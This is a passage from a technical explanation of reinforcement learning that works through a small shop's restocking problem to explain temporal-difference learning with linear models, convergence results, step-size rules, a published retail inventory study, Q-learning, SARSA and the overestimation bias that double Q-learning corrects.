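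With a linear value model, each update moves every weight by αδ times its feature, because there is no single entry to correct. Written as a straight line, the same estimates are 8.8 + 1.6y, where the features are a constant and the number of units, y. After the day with two customers, the constant rises by 0.32 and the slope by 0.64, so the line becomes 9.12 + 2.24y. The estimate for 1 unit also rises, from 10.4 to 11.36, although she observed nothing about a shelf with 1 unit. A second unit now seems to be worth 2.24, more than the 2 it costs to order, so one good day has changed her order at stock 1 from right to wrong. A smaller step size would have prevented this.

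### One day of revenue or the whole path

The shopkeeper could avoid bootstrapping by waiting and adding up the discounted rewards that follow. She would have to wait 21 days at γ = 0.8, and 459 days at γ = 0.99, before the remaining rewards counted for less than 1%. These whole-path returns are also noisier than one-step targets. From a full shelf under the optimal policy, a one-step target that uses the correct values has a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 3.0 for the whole-path return. Averaged over the states visited, the variance of the whole-path return is 1/(1 − γ²) times the one-step variance, or 2.8 times at γ = 0.8 and 50 times at γ = 0.99. But whole-path returns contain no errors from earlier estimates.

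Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out when bootstrapping needs less data. Their example is a company that tests 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors to each version click through to a shared checkout page, and some of those buy. The direct method records the share of each version's visitors who buy. Temporal-difference learning instead multiplies each version's click rate by a single sale rate for the checkout page, estimated from the visitors to all 100 versions.

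Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click, and 10% of those who click buy. The direct estimate for a version uses about five sales, so its standard error is 45% of the true value. The bootstrapped estimate uses about 50 clicks for that version and 500 sales overall, so its standard error is 14%.

Their theorem covers any finite problem with a fixed policy and a table of values. It gives the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors when there is plenty of data. For each later state, the calculation uses the share of all paths reaching it that came through the state being valued. The ratio is the average of these shares, with more weight on later states that are visited often and have noisy outcomes. For the web pages, the ratio is 0.10. If paths from different starting states never meet before the end, the ratio is 1 and the two methods give the same estimates.

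Bootstrapping helps even more with the differences between values, which decisions depend on. In a simulated problem with 120 steps and five states at each step, Cheikhi and Russo found that bootstrapping made the mean squared error about 5 times smaller for a single value and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two. Once two paths have reached the same state, both estimates contain the same value for it, so any error in that value cancels in the difference. In the shop, a path that starts with 1 unit usually reaches the same state as one that starts with 2 within a day or two.

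The saving relies on the Markov assumption. If some page versions attract more serious buyers, the checkout page is not one state, and pooling the groups gives biased estimates. Recording the version as part of the state removes the bias but also prevents any pooling.

The TD(λ) methods lie between the two. Their target is a weighted average of the targets that use one real day, two real days and so on before turning to an estimate, with weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ on the target that uses n real days. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the whole-path return. The shopkeeper doesn't have to wait for the longer targets. She keeps a list with one number per feature, and each day she multiplies the list by γλ and adds the features of the current shelf. She then changes each weight by αδ times its entry in the list, so each temporal difference also corrects the predictions for earlier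 days.

### What the weights settle on for a fixed policy

With a table, the estimates converge to the true values of the policy. A linear model usually cannot represent those values, so its estimates converge to different ones.

Suppose the van comes only on a random half of the mornings, and the shopkeeper fills the shelf whenever the van comes and the shelf is empty. She never changes this policy, and she fits a straight line to its values.

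| | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| True value of this policy | 5.39 | 8.80 | 11.09 |
| Closest line | 5.57 | 8.40 | 11.22 |
| Line from one-step learning | 5.71 | 8.41 | 11.11 |
| That line after one exact update | 5.53 | 8.83 | 10.97 |

The closest line minimizes the mean squared error, with each shelf weighted by how often it occurs. This fit is called a projection onto the features. One-step learning settles on a slightly different line. One exact update for the policy turns that line into the last row, which is no longer straight, and the closest line to the last row is the line from one-step learning again. The weights from one-step learning therefore solve a projected version of Bellman's equation, in which an update followed by a fit leaves the values unchanged.

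Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the weights converge to this solution with probability 1. The core of the proof is that an update followed by a fit is a contraction:

1. Take two sets of values and update both. The rewards cancel, so the new gap at each state is γ times the average gap over the next states.
2. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The squared gap at each state is therefore at most γ² times the average squared gap over the next states.
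3. Average this over all states, in proportion to how often the policy visits them. The next states then occur in the same proportions, because these are the policy's long-run frequencies. The mean squared gap has shrunk by at least a factor of γ².
4. Fitting both results with the same features and the same proportions cannot widen the gap.

The third step requires each state to appear in the data as often as the policy visits it. With other proportions, a state with a large gap may be rare in the sample but common among the next states, and an update can then widen the average gap. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that, for any fixed sampling proportions over two or more states, one can construct a problem and a single feature for which the weight grows without limit. Learning about one policy from another policy's data, as Q-learning does, carries the same risk. Since nobody usually knows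 the long-run frequencies in advance, the practical way to match them is to follow the policy.

The theorem also requires that every state can be reached from every other, that the long-run frequencies of the states settle, that no feature is a linear combination of the others, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It holds only for linear models and, as the authors point out, does not cover a policy that changes with the estimates. They also showed that the values can diverge for a contrived nonlinear model with one parameter and three states, even when the run follows the policy. The model's possible values form a spiral. Each update moves the values towards the right answer, but the point on the spiral nearest to the updated values lies further out.

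By the theorem, a linear model's final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the error of the closest fit, where error is the root mean square over the states visited. At λ = 0 and γ = 0.8, the factor is 5. In the example, the closest line has an error of 0.25 and the line from one-step learning has an error of 0.27. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 with λ = 0, about 11 with λ = 0.9 and 1 with λ = 1.

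A footnote in the paper gives a sharper bound. For λ = 0, the gap between the learned line and the closest line is at most γ times the learned line's error. The gap and the closest line's error are like the short sides of a right triangle whose long side is the learned line's error, so by Pythagoras' theorem the learned line's error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the closest line's error. That factor is 1.7 at γ = 0.8 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99. Both bounds are tighter for higher λ, but they apply only to the limit. Experiments going back to 1988 found that a λ below 1 often gets close to the limit sooner.

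### Solving for the weights directly

In the limit, the temporal differences average zero, and they also average zero after each is multiplied by any one of the features. These conditions are linear equations in the weights, one for each feature, so the owner can collect them during the run and solve them. This is least-squares temporal-difference learning, and it needs no step size. In the example, 29 typical days contain 9 with an empty shelf, 8 with one unit and 12 with two. The equations for the constant θ₁ and the slope θ₂ add up to:

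5.8θ₁ + 6.4θ₂ = 50.4

6.4θ₁ + 25.6θ₂ = 105.6

The solution is θ₁ = 5.71 and θ₂ = 2.70, which gives the line in the table. This method takes more work per day. With 231 features, the owner has to update 53,361 coefficients, compared with 231 weights in the simple method.

Recursive least squares fits the weights to the targets and updates the fit after every observation. Powell warns that it implicitly uses a step size of 1/n, so the first targets, which came from poor estimates, count as much as the latest. A forgetting factor slightly below 1 corrects this. With a factor of 0.99, an observation from 100 days ago counts 37% as much as today's.

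### Changing the policy

The owner wants a better policy as well as the value of the one she has. Approximate policy iteration alternates between the two:

1. Keep the policy fixed and simulate it many times.
2. Work backward along each simulated path to find the discounted total that followed each state.
3. Fit new weights to these totals, or learn them with temporal differences.
4. Switch to the greedy policy for the new weights, and return to step 1.

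With exact values, every switch improves the policy until it is optimal. Fitted values do not guarantee this, and Bertsekas writes that the policies typically end up oscillating around an optimal one. Powell warns against switching after a single simulated path, because the weights then change too fast and may diverge. The extreme version, which updates the weights and the policy every day, is the simplest to run but has few convergence results.

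Fitting values only at the states a good policy visits can help preserve that policy. Repeated line fits that gave all three stock levels equal weight led the shopkeeper to fill the shelf every day. If she follows the optimal policy and learns a line from her own days, she sees only shelves with 1 and 2 units, and the line passes exactly through their values, 11.5 and 13.33. It overestimates the value of an empty shelf, at 9.67 instead of 8.27, but that is still too low for her to choose it. The slope of 1.83 gives the optimal orders, so she keeps the policy. For models that group states, Van Roy, in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, proved limits on the loss of the resulting policy and found benefits in weighting the fit by how often that policy visits each state.

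The same effect can also trap her. Suppose she starts with the least-squares line for the true values, 8.5 + 2.53y. The slope is above 2, so she fills the shelf every morning and sees only full shelves, whose value under this policy is 13. Small updates lower the line's prediction for 2 units from 13.57 to 13 and then stop. The slope is now 2.31, still above 2, so she keeps filling the shelf. Her temporal differences average zero, so checking them doesn't reveal the mistake.

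More varied data would not remove the problem entirely. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) points out that temporal-difference learning, like the least-squares line, fits the values of states rather than the ranking of states that decides the policy.

### Exploration

To escape, the shopkeeper has to see a shelf that her policy avoids. Suppose she orders one unit fewer on a random tenth of the mornings when she plans to order. If she otherwise kept filling the shelf, the line would settle at 11.11 for 1 unit and 12.95 for 2, a slope of 1.84. Before it settles, the slope falls below 2, and she starts to wait at stock 1, as she should. From then on, she regularly sees a shelf with one unit, even without the random reductions.

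Exploration lowers her rewards while it lasts, because some of the random orders are bad. It also changes the estimates, since the temporal differences now measure the value of the policy with its random orders included, so a full shelf comes out at 12.95 instead of 13. When she has finished learning, she can drop the random orders and keep the weights.

Another way to explore is to start with estimates that are too high. If every entry in a table starts at 20, the most any state can be worth, each shelf she tries turns out worse than expected, and she moves on to the others. This works less well with a linear model, because one disappointing shelf lowers the estimates for the rest. In 2009, Powell considered exploration largely unresolved, especially when the state has many components.

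### Step sizes

The usual convergence proofs require the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the estimate can move any distance from a bad start, and a finite sum of squares, so that the effect of the noise shrinks to zero.

Powell illustrates the difficulty with a problem that has one state and no decisions. A random reward with mean c arrives every day, so the value is c/(1 − γ). Each target is the day's reward plus γ times the current estimate, and with a step size α the remaining error shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ). At γ = 0.8, the results are:

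| Step size for update n | Starting error left after 100 updates | After 10,000 updates | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8ⁿ | 43% | 43% | frozen in |
| 1/n | 34% | 14% | fades slowly |
| 10/(9 + n) | 0.6% | under 0.001% | fades |
| Always 0.1 | 13% | under 0.001% | never fades |

The first rule breaks the first condition because its steps add up to only 4, so the estimate stops improving with almost half of its starting error left. The constant step breaks the second condition. If each day's reward has a standard deviation of 2, the estimate ends up fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1, however long the run.

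The rule 1/n satisfies both conditions and is the best choice for a plain average, but here it would need 4.7 billion updates to reduce the starting error to 1%. This is because the targets keep rising as the estimate improves, and 1/n gives too little weight to the recent ones. The third rule needs 77 updates. Its constant, 10 here, depends on the problem and should be larger when the discount factor is closer to 1.

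Powell also describes a rule that sets the step from two estimates, the noise in the targets and the bias in the current value. Without noise the step is 1, and without bias it is 1/n. The rule's weakness is that it must estimate the bias from the same noisy targets, and Powell recommends a fixed formula when the noise is very high.

### The retailer inventory study

*Value function approximations (VFAs)* warns that published successes may hide a lot of testing and tuning. The 1997 study by Van Roy and colleagues is useful partly because it reports what failed.

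They simulated a warehouse that supplies one or more stores. Goods take days to reach the warehouse and more days to reach a store. Demand at each store is random, and a customer who finds the shelf empty may agree to wait for a special delivery from the warehouse. The company pays for storage, for lost sales and, in one version, for special deliveries. The state lists the goods in each place and at each stage of transport. The discount factor was 0.99, but the comparisons used average daily cost.

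The benchmark was an order-up-to policy, which every day tops up the warehouse and each store to fixed levels, counting goods already on the way. The researchers simulated many pairs of levels and kept the best.

The simplest version had one store and only three state variables. The best order-up-to policy brought the warehouse up to 10 units and the store up to 16, at a cost of 51.7 a day. The value model was a small neural network with ten hidden units. The team first tried approximate policy iteration, starting from the order-up-to policy, but the second policy was consistently far worse than the first. Daily temporal-difference updates also produced only policies far worse than the order-up-to policy.

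They then added a random number with a standard deviation of one unit to each order and rounded the result. With this change, daily learning came close to the benchmark. After 40 million simulated days, the learned policy cost 52.6 without the random additions. The researchers believed that both policies were near the optimum, but did not compute it.

The study doesn't explain in detail why the methods failed without random orders. A likely reason, as with the shopkeeper, is that an order-up-to policy restores nearly the same total every day. Simulating it therefore gives little information about any other total, and the greedy policy then relies on guesses.

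The ten-store problem had 33 state variables. Goods took two days to reach the warehouse and two more to reach a store. The best order-up-to levels were 330 for the warehouse and 23 for each store, with a cost of 1302 a day.

To limit the candidate decisions, the researchers let the program choose only two numbers each day: a warehouse order between 50 and 100 in steps of 10, and one order-up-to level for all the stores between 0 and 40 in steps of 5. They count 60 combinations, although these ranges give 54. The store level could change from day to day, unlike in the benchmark.

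The value model was linear, with 22 features:

- seven totals, for the stock at the stores, the stock at the warehouse, and the goods due to arrive at each over the next few days
- the squares of these totals
- three measures of how unevenly the stock is spread across the stores
- five products, such as store stock times warehouse stock

The researchers rescaled each feature by its mean and standard deviation in a simulation of the order-up-to policy. At first, learning diverged with large step sizes and was extremely slow with small ones. The cause was one feature, the variance between stores in the total of stock on hand and goods due within two days. The order-up-to policy brings every store to the same total whenever the warehouse has enough, so this variance stays small and so does its standard deviation. During learning, the variance reached far larger values, and dividing by the small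 standard deviation turned ordinary differences between stores into huge feature values. Learning was much faster after the researchers increased the scaling number for this feature.

| Policy | Average daily cost, 33 variables | Average daily cost, 46 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Best order-up-to levels | 1302 | 1449 |
| Linear model, small random orders | 1179 | 1318 |
| Linear model, larger random orders | 1181 | – |
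| Neural network, small random orders | 1209 | – |

The linear model cut the cost by 9.4%. A neural network with the same features did slightly worse, and doubling the random changes to the orders made no real difference. The researchers chose the step sizes by trial and error. For the linear model they kept the step size at 0.0001 throughout, which violates the second condition on step sizes.

The last version had ten stores and 46 state variables, and goods took five days to reach the warehouse and three to reach a store. The linear model had 29 features of the same kinds, and another feature, the goods due at the stores in three days, needed rescaling. The cost fell from 1449 to 1318, a saving of 9.0%.

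The savings are relative to a benchmark with only two fixed numbers, in a simulated business with identical stores and demand that doesn't depend on the previous day's demand. The researchers didn't know the optimum for the larger problems, so the study doesn't show how much more a better policy could save. They also note that the model leaves out practical issues in retailing.

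## Learning without a model: Q-learning with a table

The forward methods did not use the probabilities of the random events, but the shopkeeper still relied on part of a model. She knew what an order would cost before she placed it, and that ordering two units would put two more on the shelf. In some systems, nobody can write down even that much. A clinic that changes a patient's dose sees the patient's condition before and after, but has no formula for the effect of the dose alone.

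Q-learning needs only a record of each state, decision, reward and next state. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. According to Royal Holloway, University of London, he and Peter Dayan published the first rigorous proof of its convergence in 1992.

### From Bellman's equation to Q-learning

*On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) explains that Q-learning is value iteration carried out with samples. Value iteration needs the reward and the transition probabilities for every state and decision. Q-learning removes that need with four substitutions.

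The starting point is to store a value for each decision in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the bracket in Bellman's equation: the expected discounted reward from taking decision a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Since V(s) is the largest action value in state s, the equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

This step is exact, but it assumes that the decisions are few enough to list. The shop's table also grows from three entries to six, and Powell remarks that the step seems to make the problem harder because there are more state-decision pairs than states. In return, the maximum moves inside the average, as it did with post-decision values. The right-hand side is then a plain average over next states, which we can estimate from one day's experience.

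Q-learning then replaces the average with the one transition the shopkeeper observed, so the target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward she received. Suppose her table is already correct and she orders 2 units for an empty shelf.

| Customers | Chance | Reward | Next stock | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | −3 | 2 | 7.67 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 0 | 13.27 |

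As with temporal differences, the targets average to the true value of 10.33, though no single target equals it. The substitution relies on the Markov assumption, because without it the average would depend on how she reached the state.

Because a single target is so noisy, she can't simply write it into the table. The entry would jump between 7.67, 10.2 and 13.27 forever, and after every day without customers she would rank an order of 2 units below an order of 1, which is worth 9.5. She therefore moves the entry only part of the way, by a step size α:

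Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

This assumes step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, under the same two conditions as for temporal-difference learning.

Finally, she updates only the pair she has just tried, whereas value iteration sweeps through the whole table. Exact value iteration still works when pairs are updated in any sequence, as long as every pair keeps being updated. Q-learning has the same requirement, so she must keep trying every order at every stock level.

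The whole procedure is short:

1. Note the stock s and choose an order a, by any rule that keeps trying all of them.
2. At the end of the day, note the reward r, and the next morning note the stock s′.
3. Look up the largest entry for s′, multiply it by γ and add r.
4. Move the entry for (s, a) towards this target by the step size, and return to step 1.

To use what she has learned, she picks the order with the largest entry for the current stock. She needs to know which orders are possible, but not what effects they have.

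### One day in the shop

Suppose the shopkeeper starts with a table of zeros and a step size of 0.5. The shelf is empty, she orders 2 units, and one customer comes. She paid 3 and took in 4, so the reward is 1. All entries for the next stock are 0, so the target is 1 and the entry for this pair moves from 0 to 0.5.

A second shopkeeper has the same day but learns post-decision values, also starting from zeros. Her target for a shelf with 2 units is the revenue of 4 plus γ times the value of her best choice the next morning. According to her table, that choice is to wait, which is worth 0, so the target is 4 and she moves W(2) from 0 to 2. She compares orders by subtracting their cost from W, so this one change affects every pair that leads to a full shelf.

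| Stock | Order | True action value | Q-learning after one day | Cost plus W after one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 2 | 10.33 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 13.33 | 0 | 2 |

The three pairs that lead to a full shelf each gained 2, although she tried only one of them. But she doesn't have a better policy yet. With an empty shelf she would now order nothing, because an order costs more than the value she has recorded. The Q-learner would order 2 units again, since that is her only positive entry. Sharing experience between pairs speeds up learning, but exploration is still necessary.

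Q-learning updates also pass value from a state back to the states that lead to it. The next morning the stock is 1. If the Q-learner waits and sells the unit, her target is 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.4, where the 0.5 comes from the day before, and the entry for waiting at stock 1 becomes 2.2.

### How Q relates to post-decision values

The last column of the table uses an identity that holds for the true values too:

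Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + W(f(s, a))

As before, c(s, a) is the part of the reward that is certain when she orders, and f(s, a) is the shelf that results.

The shopkeeper can always use the full state-decision pair as y. If the whole reward is also treated as arriving after the decision, then c is 0 and Q and W are the same table. Q-learning is therefore post-decision learning with the most detailed post-decision state possible, where each pair has its own entry. Sharing entries requires knowing enough about what decisions do to tell that two different pairs lead to the same post-decision state.

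| Method | What the owner must know beforehand | Entries, one product | Entries, twenty products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration for V | All rewards and probabilities | 3 | 3.5 billion |
| Learning W from experience | The cost of an order and its effect on the shelf | 3 | 3.5 billion |
| Q-learning | Which orders are possible | 6 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

For twenty products, the Q-table would take 29 petabytes, about a million times as much as the table for W.

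### Why the table converges

Under the following conditions, every entry of the Q-table converges to the true action value with probability 1:

- There are finitely many states and decisions, and each pair has its own entry.
- The rewards have a limited variance.
- The discount factor is below 1. Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state where no more costs arise.
- For each pair separately, the step sizes used on its visits have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.

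No condition concerns how the learner picks decisions, except that the last one is impossible to meet unless every pair comes up infinitely often.

Jaakkola and colleagues prove the theorem with stochastic approximation, the theory of finding an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. Their starting point is to subtract the true values from both sides of the update, which turns it into a rule for the errors. Let D be the largest error in the table. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

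1. An update replaces part of an entry's old error with the error of the target.
2. Split the target's error into its average and the day's random deviation from that average.
3. The average part is at most γD, by the same contraction argument as for value iteration.
4. The random part averages zero and its variance is limited, so the shrinking steps smooth it away.
5. After enough visits to every pair, all errors are therefore below some level between γD and D. Call that level the new D and start again.

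Each repetition may take much longer than the one before, but nothing stops the repetitions, so the errors go to zero.

Watkins and Dayan had used a different argument, which *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) works out in full. The argument builds an artificial decision problem from the learner's own records. The shopkeeper could write each day on a card and stack the cards for each pair of stock and order, newest on top. To simulate an order, she goes through that pair's stack from the top, accepting each card with a probability equal to the step size she used that day, until she accepts one. That card determines the next stock, and from there she may use only older cards. If she accepts none, the game ends with a payoff of zero.

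With a step size of 0.5 and two cards in the stack, she accepts the newer card half the time, accepts the older one a quarter of the time, and otherwise ends the game. A Q-table that started at zero gives its newer and older targets these same weights. The card game's optimal action values therefore always equal the Q-table's entries, not just in the limit. As the stacks grow, the probabilities in the card game approach those of the real shop, so the game's optimal values approach the shop's.

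The condition on step sizes can fail even for a pair that is visited infinitely often. Suppose the shopkeeper tries a certain order on day t with probability 1/t, and uses the step size 1/t for whatever pair comes up that day. She will try the order infinitely often, but the step sizes on those days add up to only about 1.6 on average, so the entry can stall far from its true value. If she instead uses the step size 1/n on the nth visit to a pair, the sum is infinite and the theorem applies.

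### How many samples it takes

The theorem gives no date. For that, the best current results are in Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. They take rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can produce a transition for any pair on request. In each round, Q-learning draws one transition for every pair and updates the whole table. With S states and A decisions in each, the number of samples that brings every entry within ε of its true value, with high probability, is of the order

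SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

up to logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound confirms the fourth power. For a problem with four states and two decisions, and with the usual step sizes, Q-learning cannot do better.

Other methods need fewer samples than Q-learning. No method can guarantee this accuracy with fewer than about SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples, and about that many are enough for a simple method that estimates the transition probabilities from the samples and then solves the estimated model exactly. Q-learning needs more by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.8 and 100 at γ = 0.99, again ignoring constants.

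The number of samples needed grows with γ partly because values themselves can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). If the permitted error is a fixed percentage of that maximum, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the samples needed by 100 for Q-learning and by 10 for the best method.

A two-state example from the proof of the general limit shows why every method needs many samples when the horizon is long. A machine earns 1 per period until it breaks down, and then earns nothing forever. At γ = 0.99, a machine with a 0.337% chance of failing each period is worth 75, and one with a 0.300% chance is worth 77.1. In 3,000 test periods, the first would fail about 10 times on average and the second about 9 times, so nobody can reliably tell them apart from these counts. With 3,000 samples or fewer, on one of the two machines, every method has at least a one in ten chance of misjudging the value by more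 than 1.

The estimated probabilities in a model take more memory than a Q-table, and solving the model takes more computation. Q-learning itself can also be improved. Variance-reduced Q-learning works in stages. At the start of each stage, it freezes a copy of the table and uses a large batch of samples to estimate the exact update for that copy. It then uses single samples only to estimate how the update for the current table differs from the update for the copy. This difference is small, so the estimates are less noisy. The method reaches the best possible rate when the permitted error is at most 1. For larger permitted errors, Chen and colleagues know of no method without a model that does.

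In a real shop, the shopkeeper can't sample a transition for any pair she chooses, because she sees only the pairs that come up. For a single long run under a fixed policy, SA in the bound becomes 1/μ, where μ is the share of days on which the rarest pair comes up. The bound also has a second term for the time it takes the effect of the starting state to fade, and this term hardly depends on ε.

The policy that gathers the data therefore matters a great deal. If the shopkeeper picks among the possible orders at random, the rarest pair, a full shelf in the morning, comes up on 11.6% of days, so 1/μ is 8.6. A simulator that sampled all six pairs evenly would give 6. If she follows the optimal policy but orders at random on a tenth of the mornings, the rarest pair, an empty shelf with no order, comes up on 1.5% of days, and 1/μ rises to 66.

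The bounds leave out constants, so she can't use them to estimate how many years learning will take. She can instead calculate the time directly for the hardest decision in the shop, whether to order at stock 1. Suppose she already knows the exact value of every next morning. Waiting is better by 0.17, but a single target has a standard deviation of 1.3 for waiting and 2.0 for ordering, so the estimated difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 820 tries of each. With random orders, each choice comes up on 16% of days, so she needs about 5,150 days, or 14 years. Learning W takes about 1,950 days, because W(1) and W(2) are also updated on mornings that begin with an empty or full shelf.

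She would lose at most 0.5 from a wrong answer here, so she may not care. A simulator would get through 5,150 days almost at once, but somebody would have to know a good deal about the shop to build it.

### Learning about one policy while following another

The Q-learning target uses the largest table entry for the next state, whatever the shopkeeper does there. She can therefore order at random and still learn the value of ordering optimally. This is called off-policy learning, and it does not put convergence at risk when the table has a separate entry for every state-action pair.

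SARSA is the on-policy counterpart. It takes its name from the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Its target contains the entry for the decision that the learner really takes next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

The daily temporal-difference update for shelves applied the same idea to post-decision values, since it used the order the shopkeeper placed the next morning. If she always takes the decision with the largest entry, a′ is the maximiser and the two rules are the same. They differ only when she explores, because SARSA's entries then include the cost of her random decisions.

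*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example in which the best decision depends on how much the learner explores. At γ = 0.9, the first decision is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9 to a learner that never explores. If half of all decisions are exploratory, the values are 58.6 and 58.8, so the second decision is better. The first decision leads to a state where a random choice can lose a lot of reward.

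The same reversal occurs in the shop if a randomly chosen possible order replaces the shopkeeper's own on half of the mornings. An empty shelf is then more dangerous, because she may leave it empty by accident, so it is better to keep the shelf fuller. At stock 1, SARSA values ordering at 10.43 and waiting at 10.41, so ordering ranks higher. Q-learning, using the same days, values them at 11.33 and 11.5, so waiting ranks higher. SARSA also ranks waiting higher when the random share is below about 45%.

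The right answer depends on what happens after learning. If the random orders stop, she should wait, which is the answer Q-learning gives. If a robot will keep exploring near a staircase for as long as it runs, a policy that accounts for the robot's random moves is better.

Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA also reaches the optimal values if the learner tries every decision infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting and its choices become greedy in the limit. Exploring with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1, satisfies both conditions. Of these conditions, Q-learning needs only the first, so it never has to reduce its exploration rate.

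Like fitted Q-iteration, Q-learning can also use old records. The shopkeeper could buy a previous owner's ledgers and run Q-learning on them without opening the shop. However, the learned values can be wrong if the ledgers leave out some state-action pairs. For example, if the ledgers contain every kind of order except an order at stock 1, no record corrects the entry for that order. If she starts all entries at 20, an optimistic value that encourages exploration when she runs the shop herself, that entry stays at 20. It is then used in the targets for other pairs, which raises the estimated value of an empty shop to 16, when its true value is 10.33.

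A learner of post-decision values would not have this problem. An order at stock 1 leads to a full shelf, and the ledgers contain many full shelves, so she would value that order at 11.33 without having seen an order at stock 1.

### Why the maximum pushes values up

The maximum in the target tends to be too high when the table entries are noisy. Suppose two decisions are both worth exactly 10, and each estimate is independently off by 1, up or down with equal chance. The larger estimate is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, so it averages 10.5, even though each estimate is right on average. With ten such decisions, the largest estimate is almost always 11.

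The bias accumulates because the target for one state uses the estimates for the next. An excess of 0.5 at every state adds up to γ × 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.8 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. If the step sizes shrink as the theorem requires, the noise fades and the bias fades with it, but both remain if the step size is constant.

A bias that was equal everywhere would not change any decision, and in the shop it is nearly equal. If every entry is off by 1 in either direction, the maximum is too high by 0.29 for an empty shelf and by 0.46 at stock 1. For a full shelf there is no choice to make, so the maximum has no bias. One day of random demand averages these biases, so the three post-decision values are too high by between 0.23 and 0.27, and her orders are hardly worse.

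The bias does harm when some decisions lead to many similar options and others do not. Suppose one decision leads to a state with a single option worth 10.3, which the learner has estimated accurately, and another leads to a state with ten options worth 10 each, estimated with the same errors of 1 as before. The learner values the first state at 10.3 and the second at 11, so it makes the second decision, which is worse.

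Chen and colleagues connect this bias with the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the sample bound. With only one decision per state there is no maximum to take, and the same algorithm reaches the best possible rate. They also explain why underestimates are a smaller problem by comparing Q-learning with a second learner that has the same samples but always uses its entry for the optimal policy's decision in the next state. Q-learning takes the maximum, so its entries are never below the second learner's, whose errors shrink at the best rate. The resulting limit on underestimates is √(1 − γ) times the limit on overestimates, or a tenth as large at γ = 0.99.

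Hado van Hasselt proposed a repair in 2010, double Q-learning. It keeps two tables, A and B, and separates the choice of the best decision from its valuation:

1. After each transition, toss a coin to decide which table to update.
2. If it is A, find the decision a* with the largest entry for the next state in A.
3. Use B's entry for that decision in the target, r + γB(s′, a*), and move A's entry towards it.
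4. If it is B, swap the two tables' roles.

A lucky error that makes a decision look good in A does not raise its value in B. In the example with ten equal options, the double estimate averages 10, so the learner usually prefers the 10.3. At stock 1 in the shop, with errors of 1 in both tables, A picks the wrong order a quarter of the time, so the double estimate averages 11.46, 0.04 too low. The ordinary maximum averages 0.46 too high.

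The fix requires a second table, and each table is updated with only half the data. It also works less cleanly in a real run than in these examples, because each table is used to compute the other's targets, so their errors do not stay independent.

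## Q-learning with a linear value model: when it settles and when it fails

A Q-table for the twenty-product shop would have 3.7 × 10¹⁵ entries, so the owner needs a formula instead. The simplest is a linear value model whose features depend on both the state and the decision:

Q(s, a) ≈ θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a)

Each day, Q-learning computes the same temporal difference δ as before, but now it moves every weight in proportion to its feature:

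δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α δ φᵢ(s, a)

Suppose the model for the one-product shop has four features: a constant 1, the stock, the number of units ordered, and a feature that is 1 if the van comes and 0 if it doesn't. All weights start at zero. The shelf is empty, the shopkeeper orders 2 units and one customer comes, so the reward is 1 and δ is 1. The features of this pair are (1, 0, 2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.1), and the estimate for the pair rises from 0 to 0.6. The estimate for ordering one unit at stock 1 also rises, to 0.4, although she has never tried it.

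A linear model requires a more careful choice of step size than a table does. With α = 0.5, the estimate would jump from 0 to 3, past its target of 1, because the squared features of this state-action pair add up to 6.

Sharing experience between state-action pairs makes Q-learning practical, but the tabular method's convergence guarantee no longer holds. The weights may settle on values that give a poor policy, settle on different values in different runs, or grow without limit.

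### The projected Bellman equation with a maximum

The weights can settle only where the updates average zero. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that this is the same as solving

Qθ = Π [ r + γ P maxₐ′ Qθ ]

The bracketed term is one exact Bellman update of the current estimates Qθ, where P averages over the next states. The operator Π is the least-squares fit to the features, with each state-decision pair weighted by its share of the data.

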